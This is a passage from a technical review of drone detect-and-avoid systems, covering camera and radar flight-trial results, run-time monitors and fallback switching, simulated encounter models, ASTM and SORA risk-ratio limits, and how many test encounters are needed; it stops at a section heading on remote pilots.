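*Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (Ellis and Jennings, 2024) describes the most informative of these trials. A team from National Research Council Canada fitted a camera system and two radars to a Bell 205 helicopter, which stood in for a drone. A smaller helicopter and a single-engine aeroplane flew 80 intercepts against it, mostly near misses. One radar's data connection kept dropping, and the manufacturer asked the team not to publish its detailed results. The table covers the other two sensors.

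| | Camera (Casia X) | Radar (EchoFlight) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts analysed | 77 | 49 |
| Missed, intruder above the horizon | 2 of 59 | 9 of 35 |
| Missed, intruder below the horizon | 18 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| False tracks | 0 | 2,812 |
| Average range at first detection | 1,103 m | 1,990 m |
| Standard deviation of that range | 456 m | 1,019 m |
| Standard deviation of distance error | 225 m | 12 m |
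| Standard deviation of bearing error | 0.6° | 8.9° |

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The report lists 22 camera misses in total, two more than the sum of these rows, and classifies only 43 of the radar's 49 intercepts as above or below the horizon.

The camera missed every intruder that had the ground behind it. Ellis and Jennings think the tuning that prevented any false tracks probably also made the camera worse at detecting such aircraft. From a delivery drone at 60 metres over flat ground, most crewed aircraft appear against the sky, but in hilly country an aircraft well above the drone can have a slope behind it. The manufacturer replied that software released since the trial is much better at detecting aircraft against the ground, but it gave no figures. The trial's results apply only to the version flown.

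The radar, by contrast, detected most intruders below the horizon but produced about 57 false tracks per intercept. Its manufacturer blamed several settings, including a minimum track confidence of only 20%, when 70% or more is typical for collision avoidance. The team had preferred extra false tracks to the risk of missing an intruder. Stricter settings would remove many of the false tracks, but the trial did not measure how many real aircraft the radar would then miss.

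The camera also measures bearing more accurately than the radar but distance much less accurately, as their geometry would suggest. For an aircraft one kilometre away, the camera's typical bearing error amounts to about 10 metres sideways and the radar's to about 155. On average, the camera placed the helicopter 180 metres too far away, possibly because its system sometimes misclassified the helicopter as a small aeroplane. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, that error makes the estimated time to closest approach 3.6 seconds too long.

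The average detection ranges exclude aircraft that a sensor never detected, and the recorded ranges vary widely. At a closing speed of 85 metres per second, the camera's average range leaves 13 seconds before a collision, but a detection one standard deviation closer leaves less than eight. Both sensors' average ranges are less than half the minimum radar detection range of 2.5 nautical miles (4,630 metres) that NASA's *FT6 SC228 Outbrief* (2020) recommends for drones whose remote pilots choose the manoeuvre.

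None of the encounters had a low sun behind the intruder. The team did not plan its flights around sun angle, and its safety rules required visual contact before the aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other. This requirement excluded encounters in which a human would have struggled to see the other aircraft, including any in fog.

### Background, size and weather

Kapoor and colleagues' flights with ViSafe suggest the same weakness against the ground. They flew small drones towards each other in head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters, and recorded no near misses in six runs with the intruder above the horizon, but four in six with it below. Six runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the team's simulations show a similar difference, with near misses in 10% of runs above the horizon and 91% below. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless write that ViSafe "consistently ensures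 self-separation across diverse scenarios".

An average distance, like an overall detection rate, can hide dangerous encounters. The closest approach averaged 59 metres for encounters above the horizon and 60 metres for those below it, although all four near misses were below. The below-horizon distances varied much more, so a few wide passes offset the near misses in the average.

To estimate how range depends on the intruder's size, the ViSafe team started from the 14 pixels that its detector needs for a 95% chance of tracking an aircraft. With the team's cameras, this gives a maximum reliable range of

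R = 163.2 · l

where l is the diagonal of the intruder seen from the front. The result is about 700 metres for a helicopter with a diagonal of 4.27 metres, 525 for the team's fixed-wing drone and 287 for its six-rotor drone. The formula depends only on size. Haze lowers an aircraft's contrast without changing how many pixels it covers, so the formula would give the same range in haze as in clear air.

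The team varied the weather only in simulation, with ten combinations of cloud and time of day. It reports that some combinations caused detection failures and raised the risk, but it published risk ratios only for all ten together.

Recordings can cover more weather than a single set of flights. Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which was used to train ViSafe's detector, has more than 3.3 million labelled frames from about 5,000 two-minute sequences. *AirTrack* (2022) reports that the middle half of the labelled distances run from 600 to 2,000 metres, a useful range for avoidance. But only 5% of the sequences have poor visibility. *AirTrack* held out a tenth of the data for evaluation. If that tenth resembled the rest, it contained about 25 poor-visibility sequences, too few to affect an overall score much.

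The distance labels need checking too. *Long Range Object-Level Monocular Depth Estimation for UAVs* (2023) reports wrong labels for some objects less than 10 metres away. These errors hardly matter for avoidance, which has to begin hundreds of metres away, but they would distort any average that included them.

Radar does not need light, and in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), a small drone's radar detected 94% to 100% of thrown balls at three to five metres, in both light and darkness. Smoke shifted the average measured position by at most 23 centimetres, less than the radar's ordinary error. However, the smallest non-metallic ball triggered avoidance in only 70% of throws in smoke. These results all come from within five metres of the drone, so they support using radar in darkness and smoke but provide little evidence of how far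 away a radar can detect a glider in rain.

Microphones are also unaffected by glare. SARA's *PANCAS Final Report* (2022) describes a microphone-based system on a Puma, a small fixed-wing drone. The company concluded from flight tests and simulation that the system met the ASTM standard for detect and avoid on coastguard and border patrol missions. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so the tracking software has to correct for how far an aircraft moves in that time. At 50 metres per second, an aircraft a kilometre away would be about 150 metres from its detected position.

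For lidar, DJI's warnings about sun and droplets come without any figures for missed objects.

| Condition | Measured | Still to be flown |
|---|---|---|
| Ground behind the intruder | Camera missed 18 of 18, radar 1 of 8 | The same test with newer camera software |
| Low sun behind the intruder | No encounters in the Canadian trial | Approaches at several sun angles |
| Haze | A small share of Amazon's recordings | Approaches at several measured visibilities |
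| Rain or a wet lens | No detection ranges in these trials | Approaches with a known amount of water |
| Darkness or smoke | Radar with thrown balls, within 5 m | Aircraft at hundreds of metres |
| Small intruders | ViSafe's range estimates for two drones | Flights that measure the maximum range |

### Measuring the condition directly

The simplest monitors measure a condition known to harm detection; the visibility rule, for example, measures image contrast. ASSURE's *A51 Final Report* (2021) demonstrates an image-quality metric that can help determine the extra safety margin a drone's controller needs in different visual conditions. A drone could use such a metric to slow down as image quality falls, before it has to abandon its route.

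Engineers can test this kind of monitor one condition at a time, but it can only detect the conditions they thought to measure. A rain sensor and a light sensor would probably have given normal readings during the Canadian camera's 18 misses against the ground. These monitors can also raise an alarm when the detector is still working, since one aircraft may remain visible in a drizzle that hides another. To measure how often each error occurs, a team would have to record the monitor and the detector together during encounters, which none of the trials above did.

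### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, looks for images unlike those the network was trained on. It learns what the training images have in common, usually from the values they produce inside the network, and scores each new image by how much it differs from them. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the network's output.

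Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should reject wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, because an unfamiliar image is only a rough sign that the output may be wrong. Their examples come from a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It still recognised a cat after the researchers had brightened the picture until it was almost washed out, but it misclassified a familiar input, an unaltered picture of a frog.

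The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar input is also unclear. As the researchers brightened the test pictures in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At the first step, a monitor that rejected every picture would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

The team then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would help. They simulated one by using the known source of each picture, and ran it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar data. Such a detector should help most with objects from classes the network never learned, because the network cannot classify them correctly. On those sets, it still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar pictures. It did worse when the unfamiliar data were familiar pictures that had been altered, much as a wet lens would alter an image.

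Real monitors miss some of a network's errors and reject some of its correct outputs. One, Outside-the-Box, draws boundaries around the values that training images produce inside the network and rejects anything outside them. On average, it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of its rejections were correct. When the researchers drew the boundaries without misclassified training images, it caught 77% of errors, and almost the same share of its rejections were correct.

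Those shares depend on how common errors are. If 40% of the network's outputs in the test were wrong, a monitor that caught 77% of them, with 68% of its rejections correct, would also have rejected about 24% of the correct outputs. If only 1% of outputs were wrong in flight, and the monitor rejected the same shares of wrong and correct outputs, it would raise about 31 false alarms for each error it caught. A single rejection from such a monitor would not be reliable enough to switch a drone to a fallback mode.

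Guérin and colleagues also set most monitors' thresholds using the correct answers for the test data, which a manufacturer would not have for future flights. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose a threshold for threats not known in advance, and likewise evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs.

These experiments used classifiers, which always give an answer, but a detector can also fail by reporting nothing. The Canadian camera's misses show how a monitor that checks for unfamiliar input could overlook such a failure. Fields and trees fill the lower part of most frames, so an image of an aircraft in front of them can look ordinary even when the detector misses the aircraft. By contrast, a glider against an unusually red sky might look unfamiliar but still be easy to detect.

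*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting a network's output when the internal features that the network normally relies on are missing. This could catch confident but unsupported outputs from images that look normal. The method suits landing because the runway should be in view. But a collision-avoidance camera has no aircraft in view for most of the flight, so missing aircraft features usually mean that the sky is empty.

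### Comparing sensors

A cross-check compares what two sensors report. If a radar has a track but the camera detects no aircraft in that direction, either the camera has missed something or the radar track is false. This check can reveal a missed aircraft even when the image looks normal and nobody knows why the camera missed it.

The Canadian results suggest that such a check could expose most of the camera's misses below the horizon, where the radar detected seven of eight intruders and the camera detected none. But with the settings used, the check would also have to deal with about 57 false radar tracks per intercept, each of which would look like an aircraft the camera had missed. Because of the radar's bearing errors, the software would also have to search a wide area of the image for a match.

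Timing also limits the check, because the radar's average detection range was almost 900 metres longer than the camera's, and it is normal for only the radar to have a track at first. If the monitor waits until the other aircraft is 650 metres away, at the lower end of the camera's usual range, 13 seconds remain before a collision at a closing speed of 50 metres per second. The drone can act sooner, however, by using the radar track to choose a manoeuvre. Unlike a rain sensor, a second sensor that tracks aircraft can therefore support a fallback as well as a monitor.

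| Kind of monitor | What triggers it | Measured performance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Rain, light or image quality outside a limit | No error rates for aircraft detection | Causes nobody chose to measure |
| Unfamiliar input | Image or network features unlike the training data | Outside-the-Box caught 75–77% of errors; about a third of its rejections were wrong (everyday images) | Errors on familiar images |
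| Cross-check | Sensors disagree | No trial of the complete check; the radar alone detected 7 of 8 aircraft below the horizon | Aircraft that both sensors miss |

The figures in this table come from different tasks, so readers cannot use them to rank the three monitors. To compare the monitors, a team would have to run all three on the same drone during the same encounters and count each one's missed detector failures and unnecessary switches.

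### Automatic switching in practice

Experiments with other aircraft functions have shown that a monitor can start a fallback automatically. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line in camera images. Separate monitors estimate the same distance from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system uses the monitor estimate with the highest confidence, and slows or stops the aircraft if it is likely to stray too far from the line.

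The developers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. It steered badly, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The cross-check worked under this change of light, but the slides do not include the number of runs or how often the monitor was wrong. The system also has a detector for unfamiliar input, but uses it only to help decide when the network can recover from an intervention. This is a sensible use for an uncertain signal because the other monitors still check the aircraft's position.

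Slowing down gives the taxiing network time to improve its estimate, and stopping is normally safe, unlike hovering in the path of another aircraft.

NASA has tested automatic switching in the air. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, flew an eight-rotor drone with a separate computer that monitored the flight and could command the autopilot. On 61 flights the computer only logged the commands it would have given. On another 54 it could carry them out. The main thresholds were precise enough to audit:

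| Problem | Threshold | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle nearby | Less than 50 ft away | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight remaining | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control signal below its minimum pulse length | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels set at 6 satellites and 10 m uncertainty | Land immediately |
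| Possible loss of control above people | Combined score for likelihood and harm | Assigned or immediate landing |

On one flight the drone hovered twice near buildings, headed for its assigned landing point as it approached a crowd, then began an immediate landing over a denser crowd. When two problems occurred together, it carried out the higher-priority response, as designed. The buildings and crowds existed only in the software, and the team raised the calculated risk of losing control by entering a constant strong wind as an input.

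The flights are good evidence that the software can detect these conditions and change the autopilot's mode. They are weaker evidence that the fallback ends safely, because the pilot took over after each switch and the team did not evaluate how the autopilot flew after that. The team also reports no false-alarm rates, and none of the monitors checked whether a camera could still detect traffic.

The researchers expected their system to order a hover as the drone neared a virtual building. Instead, an unplanned but real drop in the telemetry signal triggered the autopilot's own failsafe, and the drone turned towards its landing point. This is relevant to collision avoidance because a detect-and-avoid system would be a third program on board that could issue conflicting commands. Ancel and colleagues planned to study how to coordinate the three programs next.

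According to Flying's *Honeywell Successfully Tests Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid System*, Honeywell flew two small drones directly at each other, and a radar system on one took control from the autopilot, chose a manoeuvre and returned control once the danger had passed. Honeywell then made the test harder by having the intruder approach from below, so that the radar had to detect it against ground clutter. The radar was working throughout, so the test did not cover a handover caused by a failing sensor.

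In 2021, Boeing demonstrated learned decision logic on a full-sized aircraft, a Cessna Caravan. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe the system in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. They trained a network by trial and error in simulation to steer around one other aircraft. It succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and most failures began with the aircraft already too close. Because of the failures, they say the system needs a run-time monitor that can request a new route or switch to a backup. The network relies on perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, so the work does not address degraded sensors.

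### How many encounters a trial needs

Flight trials can give strong evidence about the conditions they sample. If a detector finds all 59 aircraft it is tested on in one set of conditions, a regulator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar aircraft there. The Canadian camera missed two of 59 aircraft above the horizon, so its true miss rate there could be as high as about 12%.

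The number of flights needed grows quickly when conditions are tested in combination. If a manufacturer tests a good and a bad value of five conditions (sun angle, haze, water on the lens, background and intruder size), there are 32 combinations, and 59 encounters in each would make 1,888. The Canadian team flew 80 intercepts in 14.7 hours. At that pace, 1,888 encounters would take almost 350 hours, not counting days spent waiting for the required weather, such as a low sun just after rain.

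Test flights in whatever weather occurs can miss dangerous combinations of conditions. If one encounter in 100 combines a low sun with a wet lens, a trial of 80 random encounters has a 45% chance of including none. The manufacturer therefore has to seek out the combinations that its engineers consider most dangerous. The engineers will not think of every dangerous combination, and simulation can cover others only if it reproduces how the real sensor fails.

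Safety rules also limit test flights. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes encounters between two Cessnas with strict constraints near the point of closest approach. These constraints mainly affect tests of the avoidance manoeuvre, since detection should happen much earlier.

A manufacturer could therefore measure detection in glare without putting two aircraft on a collision course. It could mount the drone's camera on a tower and have a light aircraft approach from the direction of the sun, several hundred feet higher. The Canadian team used a similar layout for some of its flights, with the intruder passing above a hovering helicopter. Engineers could wet the lens between passes and record the detector and its monitor together. An afternoon of such passes would show how much the sun and the water reduce detection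 range, separately and together, and whether the monitor raises an alarm before the detector fails.

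## Simulated encounters

How often a drone will collide depends on more than its detector's range. The other aircraft's path also matters, since an aircraft detected late might have passed at a safe distance anyway, and one detected early might turn towards the drone. Edwards and Mackay explain in *Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid* that a sensor's performance interacts with the rest of the system in complex ways, so engineers typically use fast simulations to find out how good the sensor has to be. Simulation can cover far more encounters than flight trials, but the results depend on the traffic and sensor errors that the engineers put in.

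### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move near each other. Engineers began building such models from radar data in the 1980s to test TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers first search the raw tracks for encounters and extract the relevant variables. A program then learns a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, from these data. One table might give the chance that an aircraft flying at 800 feet and 90 knots will begin a left turn in the next second. *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (2021) reports that the models from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which many safety studies use, often draw on hundreds of thousands of flight hours.

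To create an encounter, the software draws a starting position, speed and heading for each aircraft, then draws their turns and climbs second by second. If no controller is directing the aircraft, it can draw each one's values independently. Otherwise it has to draw them together, because a controller's instructions to one aircraft often depend on the other. The simulator flies each encounter with and without the avoidance system, usually several times with different random errors.

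Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, calculate the risk ratio as

risk ratio = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(NMAC with the system)ᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ · P(NMAC without it)ᵢ

where *i* runs over the encounters and wᵢ is a weight from the encounter model. Weights let engineers simulate rare encounters more often than they happen. If head-on encounters make up 2% of real encounters but 20% of the simulated ones, each gets a weight of 0.1.

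The mix of traffic in a simulation can change the result as much as the drone's design. Excluding balloons from the MK30 simulations by Callari and colleagues raises the better policy's risk ratio from 0.035 to 0.080 (33 collisions out of 414), so the same drone would look more than twice as dangerous in a region without ballooning.

The starting distance matters too. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger collision avoidance may not suit a test of whether a drone can stay well clear. If every encounter begins 15 seconds before a collision, a system that needs 30 seconds to stay well clear will always fail. Tests of a fallback mode must also begin early enough for the monitor to recognise the problem.

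Encounter models describe only motion, so engineers have to add light and weather. They can calculate the sun's angle from the time, place and heading of each simulated flight. Haze is harder to add because it changes the mix of traffic as well as the image. Many private pilots stay on the ground in poor visibility, while an air ambulance may still fly. In their review, Katz and colleagues warn that there may be too few data to model new types of aircraft accurately.

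### Limits in the standards

Two sets of limits matter most for small drones. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), or F3442, covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. JARUS (2019), the group of regulators behind SORA, set the limits for SORA's levels of tactical mitigation (avoiding traffic after take-off).

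| Standard | Case | Highest collision or NMAC risk ratio | Highest ratio for loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3442-23 | Intruder broadcasts by ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| ASTM F3442-23 | Intruder has only a transponder, or neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| SORA | Low level | 0.66 | None |
| SORA | Medium level | 0.33 | None |
| SORA | High level | 0.10 | None |

ASTM's 2025 edition of the specification replaced the 2023 edition in May 2025, so a manufacturer needs to check its limits against the newer text. The numbers may change again, because in July 2025 the committee began work on *Revision of F3442-25* (2025), which will review research on the risk ratios and update the requirements if necessary. ASTM is also preparing a separate *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, which covers systems that rely on other aircraft's broadcasts and may use different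 risk criteria.

For encounters between two drones, the 2025 edition defines a smaller near-miss volume but defers setting the limits. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, derives such a volume from the risk of collision when neither aircraft takes avoiding action.

The ASTM and SORA figures are not directly comparable, because SORA's apply to the complete system and ASTM's apply only to a system working as designed, with its normal sensor performance and delays. ASTM limits equipment failures separately, to less than one loss of function per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than one per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace.

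Both of ASTM's requirements could fail to cover a camera dazzled by glare. The camera still delivers pictures, so a manufacturer might not count glare as a loss of function. The simulated encounters might also omit glare, because ASTM's 2023 text specifies realistic speeds, climb rates and geometries but does not list light or weather. However, the same text requires the manufacturer to derive the equipment's limitations from those of the encounter set. A regulator could use this clause to prohibit flight towards a low sun if the simulated encounters did not include it.

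SORA's limits also determine how effective the avoiding manoeuvre must be. At the low level, a drone that detects half of the aircraft and does nothing about the rest has to prevent 68% of collisions with those it detects to meet the limit of 0.66. At the medium level, a drone that detects nine in ten has to prevent 74%.

### How the limits compare with human pilots

Pilots can rarely see a small drone in time, so the drone has to provide all the protection that two pilots would give each other. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) tests ASTM's limits against that standard. The team recorded when pilots spotted other aircraft in flight, fitted the standard model of visual search to 431 encounters, and used the fitted model to simulate encounters between two light aircraft.

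| Pilots' response | NMAC risk ratio, one pilot avoiding | NMAC risk ratio, both avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard turn after 12 seconds | 0.775 | 0.584 |
| Standard turn after 3 seconds | 0.625 | 0.331 |
| Turn at three times the standard rate after 3 seconds | 0.503 | 0.247 |

ASSURE concludes that the results support ASTM's limits of 0.30 for near mid-air collisions and 0.50 for loss of well clear. Its main example is a turn at three times the standard rate after six seconds, which gives ratios of 0.297 and 0.481. But in the case it calls standard, the near mid-air collision ratio is 0.584. The simulation therefore supports 0.30 as a cautious limit, stricter than what two ordinary pilots achieve.

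The third decimal place in the near-miss ratios means little. ASSURE says the results come from a set of 10,000 encounters, but the ratios are all multiples of 1/320. This fits the team's smaller set of 100 encounters, in which 32 ended in a near miss without avoidance and the team ran each one ten times. The 95% margin of error on 0.297 is between ±0.05 and ±0.16, depending on how similar the ten repeats were. Some results also run in the wrong direction. For example, with one pilot avoiding at the standard turn rate, a 12-second delay comes out slightly safer than a nine-second one.

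### Results for ACAS sXu and similar logic

ACAS sXu is the small-drone member of the ACAS X family, developed by Lincoln Laboratory with the FAA, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. According to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, it helps small drones avoid aircraft and other drones near obstacles and terrain. ASTM intends it as a reference design for F3442. *ACAS X*, published by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of virtual flight hours for the whole family. Neither source gives a risk ratio for sXu, so neither shows by what margin it meets the limits.

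A published risk ratio would apply only to the sensors and traffic in the simulation. Ellis and Jennings conclude from their flight trials that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own risk-ratio assessment. A manufacturer that connects sXu to a new camera cannot reuse a ratio calculated for a different sensor.

The 2022 study by Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues gives results for related logic designed for helicopters and air taxis. In one test, a hovering aircraft had to avoid an aeroplane that could approach from any direction.

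| Type of manoeuvre | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Climb or descend | 0.028 |
| Turn | 0.172 |
| Change speed | 0.209 |

Although the ratios for turning and changing speed look similar, collisions under the turning logic were spread fairly evenly over the angles of approach, while those under the speed logic clustered around head-on and overtaking encounters. Slowing down on a collision course with head-on traffic only delays the collision, so no adjustment of the speed logic will prevent it.

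### Results for each part of the ODD

A drone can meet a limit on its average risk ratio with no protection in one part of its ODD. Suppose its risk ratio is 0.15 in most conditions but 1.0 when the sun is low ahead, and that a tenth of the collisions that would happen without avoidance occur in low sun. The total is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.235, below ASTM's limit of 0.30. If its risk ratio in other conditions were 0.10, low sun could account for 22% of those collisions and the drone would still meet the limit.

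Manufacturers should therefore divide the ODD into cells and report a ratio for each. A cell is a combination of ranges, such as visibility of 5 to 7.5 kilometres, the sun 20 to 45 degrees from the camera's line of sight, and a light aeroplane as the intruder. They should also give the number of simulated encounters in each cell and the share of real encounters expected to fall in it. An operator in a hazy valley could then recalculate the overall ratio for local conditions.

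A good system will fail in some cells by chance if there are enough of them. With 100 cells, each tested so that an acceptable system has a 5% chance of failing, such a system will fail in about five. The manufacturer can then run more encounters in those cells, as long as it uses new random draws and reports the first result too. It should also define the cells before it sees the results, so that it can't merge a bad cell with a good neighbour.

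### Including the fallback in the total

A fallback mode needs its own risk ratio because other aircraft do not disappear when the drone leaves its ODD. Suppose 95% of encounters occur inside the ODD, where the ratio is 0.10, and 5% occur outside it, where the fallback achieves 0.60. The total is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.125

If the monitor misses half of the exits, and the drone has no protection in those encounters, the total becomes

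0.95 × 0.10 + 0.025 × 0.60 + 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.135

The total rises by only 8%, but all the extra risk is in encounters outside the ODD, where the ratio rises by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80. Someone who looks only at the total could easily conclude that the monitor hardly matters.

Unnecessary switches to the fallback can do more harm. The table below starts with 10,000 encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance, and shows how many still do. In the last two rows, the monitor also switches the drone to its fallback in 10% of the encounters inside the operational design domain (ODD).

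| Monitor | Inside the ODD (9,500) | Outside the ODD (500) | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 950 | 300 | 1,250 | 0.125 |
| Misses half of the exits | 950 | 400 | 1,350 | 0.135 |
| Switches unnecessarily in 10% of encounters | 1,425 | 300 | 1,725 | 0.173 |
| Makes both errors | 1,425 | 400 | 1,825 | 0.183 |

The unnecessary switches add almost five times as many near misses as the missed exits, because far more encounters take place inside the ODD. With both errors, the drone would narrowly exceed the limit of 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their position. A better fallback would reduce the risk outside the ODD, the number of near misses caused by unnecessary switches, and the pressure to loosen the threshold.

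The calculation assumes that, without avoidance, encounters inside and outside the ODD are equally likely to end in a near miss. This may not hold in haze, because the other pilot cannot see well either. If encounters outside the ODD were twice as likely to end in a near miss, they would account for 9.5% of the baseline near misses instead of 5%, and the total with a perfect monitor would rise from 0.125 to 0.148.

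### How many runs are enough

Even if none of *n* independent runs ends in failure, the true failure rate could be above zero. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A manufacturer therefore needs about 300 failure-free runs to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

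EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) applies the same rule to the reliability of the whole drone. It calls for at least 30, 300 or 3,000 test hours without a failure at the three lowest of SORA's six risk levels. It describes this approach as infeasible at the higher levels because it would take too many hours.

Real encounters are too rare to provide such numbers quickly. According to ASTM's 2025 edition, a drone in typical airspace is expected to encounter crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. At that rate, one drone would need more than three years to collect 300 encounters, in whatever weather they occurred. A simulator can run that many in minutes, under any chosen conditions.

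Most cells will contain some failures, so the manufacturer has to estimate a ratio instead of relying on failure-free runs. To measure a ratio of 0.10 to within 0.02, it needs about 860 encounters in each cell that would end in a near miss without avoidance. For 32 cells, the total is roughly 28,000 encounters, which are easy to run in simulation.

The runs have to be independent. Ten repeats of one geometry with slightly different sensor noise provide less information than ten different geometries. In ASSURE's smaller set, 320 clean runs would have suggested a failure rate below 1%, but if the repeats always gave the same result, the 32 geometries would support only a bound of 9%. The bound also applies only to the simulator, so if the camera model leaves out glare, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about how the drone handles it.

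### Testing the switch itself

Random encounters seldom test a switch to the fallback mode at its most dangerous moment. If the drone leaves its ODD at a random second of a 20-minute flight, the chance that it does so in a particular second of an avoidance manoeuvre is one in 1,200. Engineers therefore have to construct such cases deliberately.

The engineers can begin by running the same encounter twice, once just inside the ODD and once just outside. For the delivery drone, which has a visibility limit of 7.5 kilometres, the only difference might be visibility of 7.6 or 7.4 kilometres. A large increase in risk between the two runs means that the fallback is much worse than the system it replaces, or that the switch itself adds risk. The engineers should also vary linked conditions together, such as visibility and closing speed.

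To test what happens when a drone leaves its operating limits during a manoeuvre, testers can simulate the same encounter repeatedly, moving the exit one second later each time, from first detection to the return to the route. If an exit made the drone break off a climb and descend back into the other aircraft's path, the results would show a sudden drop in separation.

Simultaneous failures need a similar sweep, because the order of the faults can matter. Four possible causes make six pairs. If one fault can occur at any whole second from 20 seconds before the other to 20 seconds after it, each pair has 41 timings, which makes 246 cases in all. Running each case in 1,000 encounters would take 246,000 simulations, about as many as in ASSURE's whole study.

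An optimisation program can search for dangerous cases that nobody has listed. It makes small changes to an encounter, such as a slightly earlier turn or a larger error in range, and keeps those that bring the aircraft closer together. Bak and Tran's method of working backwards from collisions serves the same purpose for networks with a limited number of states. Such a search can find failures quickly but does not show how often they would occur, so engineers have to look up how likely each case is in the encounter model. They also have to discard cases that depend on flaws in the simulator, such as an aircraft turning more sharply than any real one could.

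Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested their data-driven operational design domains (ODDs) with states on both sides of the boundary, but did not simulate a drone crossing it during an encounter. Callari and colleagues (2026) simulated complete encounters, but not a switch to a fallback. A test of that switch would combine the two methods by starting complete encounters from states on both sides of the boundary.

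In its 2025 guidance, EASA asks for flight tests at the operational limits and corners of the drone's envelope, but for general reliability rather than avoidance specifically. The guidance does not yet cover tests with deliberately induced failures because authorities are still working out how to conduct them. ASTM's planned revision includes guidance on what the people operating a drone need to know when its avoidance is degraded.

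### Whether simulated sensors fail like real ones

The best reason to trust a simulated sensor is that engineers can fit it to the real one, as Callari and colleagues did for the MK30. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out this order, with flight tests first validating the component models and simulation then producing the risk ratios.

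The ViSafe tests offer some direct support. The simulated near-miss rate below the horizon was 91%, and the six real flights produced four near misses. If the simulated rate were correct, six flights would produce four or fewer near misses about one time in ten. The flight results are therefore compatible with the simulated rate, but six flights are too few to confirm it.

Real errors tend to persist from one picture to the next, as when the Canadian camera repeatedly missed aircraft seen against the ground. Many simulators instead draw a new random error for each picture, so the errors largely cancel out.

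Whether a detector's misses are independent can make a large difference to the simulated risk, even when the average detection rate is right. Suppose a detector takes ten pictures a second and finds an aircraft in half of them. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing the aircraft for a whole second is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If the detector instead finds half of all aircraft every time and never finds the others, it misses those others for the whole encounter, and the risk ratio cannot fall much below 0.5, however good the manoeuvre.

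This problem remains when a model is fitted to flight data but lacks the relevant variable. ASSURE's estimates of how well pilots search ranged from 1,831 to 4,081 between sets of flights. The team could not tell whether geometry, the choice of pilots or something else caused the difference, partly because its model has no term for contrast. The team also flew every test in high visibility. Its simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to encounters on clear days but a poor guide to those in haze.

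Engineers can preserve the pattern of real errors by replaying them. They can record the detector's output while an aircraft approaches in low sun, then feed the whole sequence of hits, misses and range errors into simulated encounters with similar geometry. Where they have few recordings, they can make the simulated errors longer and larger until the risk ratio crosses its limit, and report how far that point is from the errors they measured. If a drone meets the limit only when its misses last less than half a second, a regulator can ask for flights to measure how long the misses last.

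## Experiments with remote pilots taking over

Some designs hand an encounter to a remote pilot, and engineers need realistic pilot response delays to simulate them. Most of the measured delays come from experiments by NASA and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in which pilots at a simulated control station steered drones around simulated traffic. The experiments supported a detect-and-avoid standard from RTCA, a US standards body. The first version covers drones above 55 pounds flying under instrument flight rules and leaves the avoidance manoeuvre to the pilot.

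### From alert to manoeuvre

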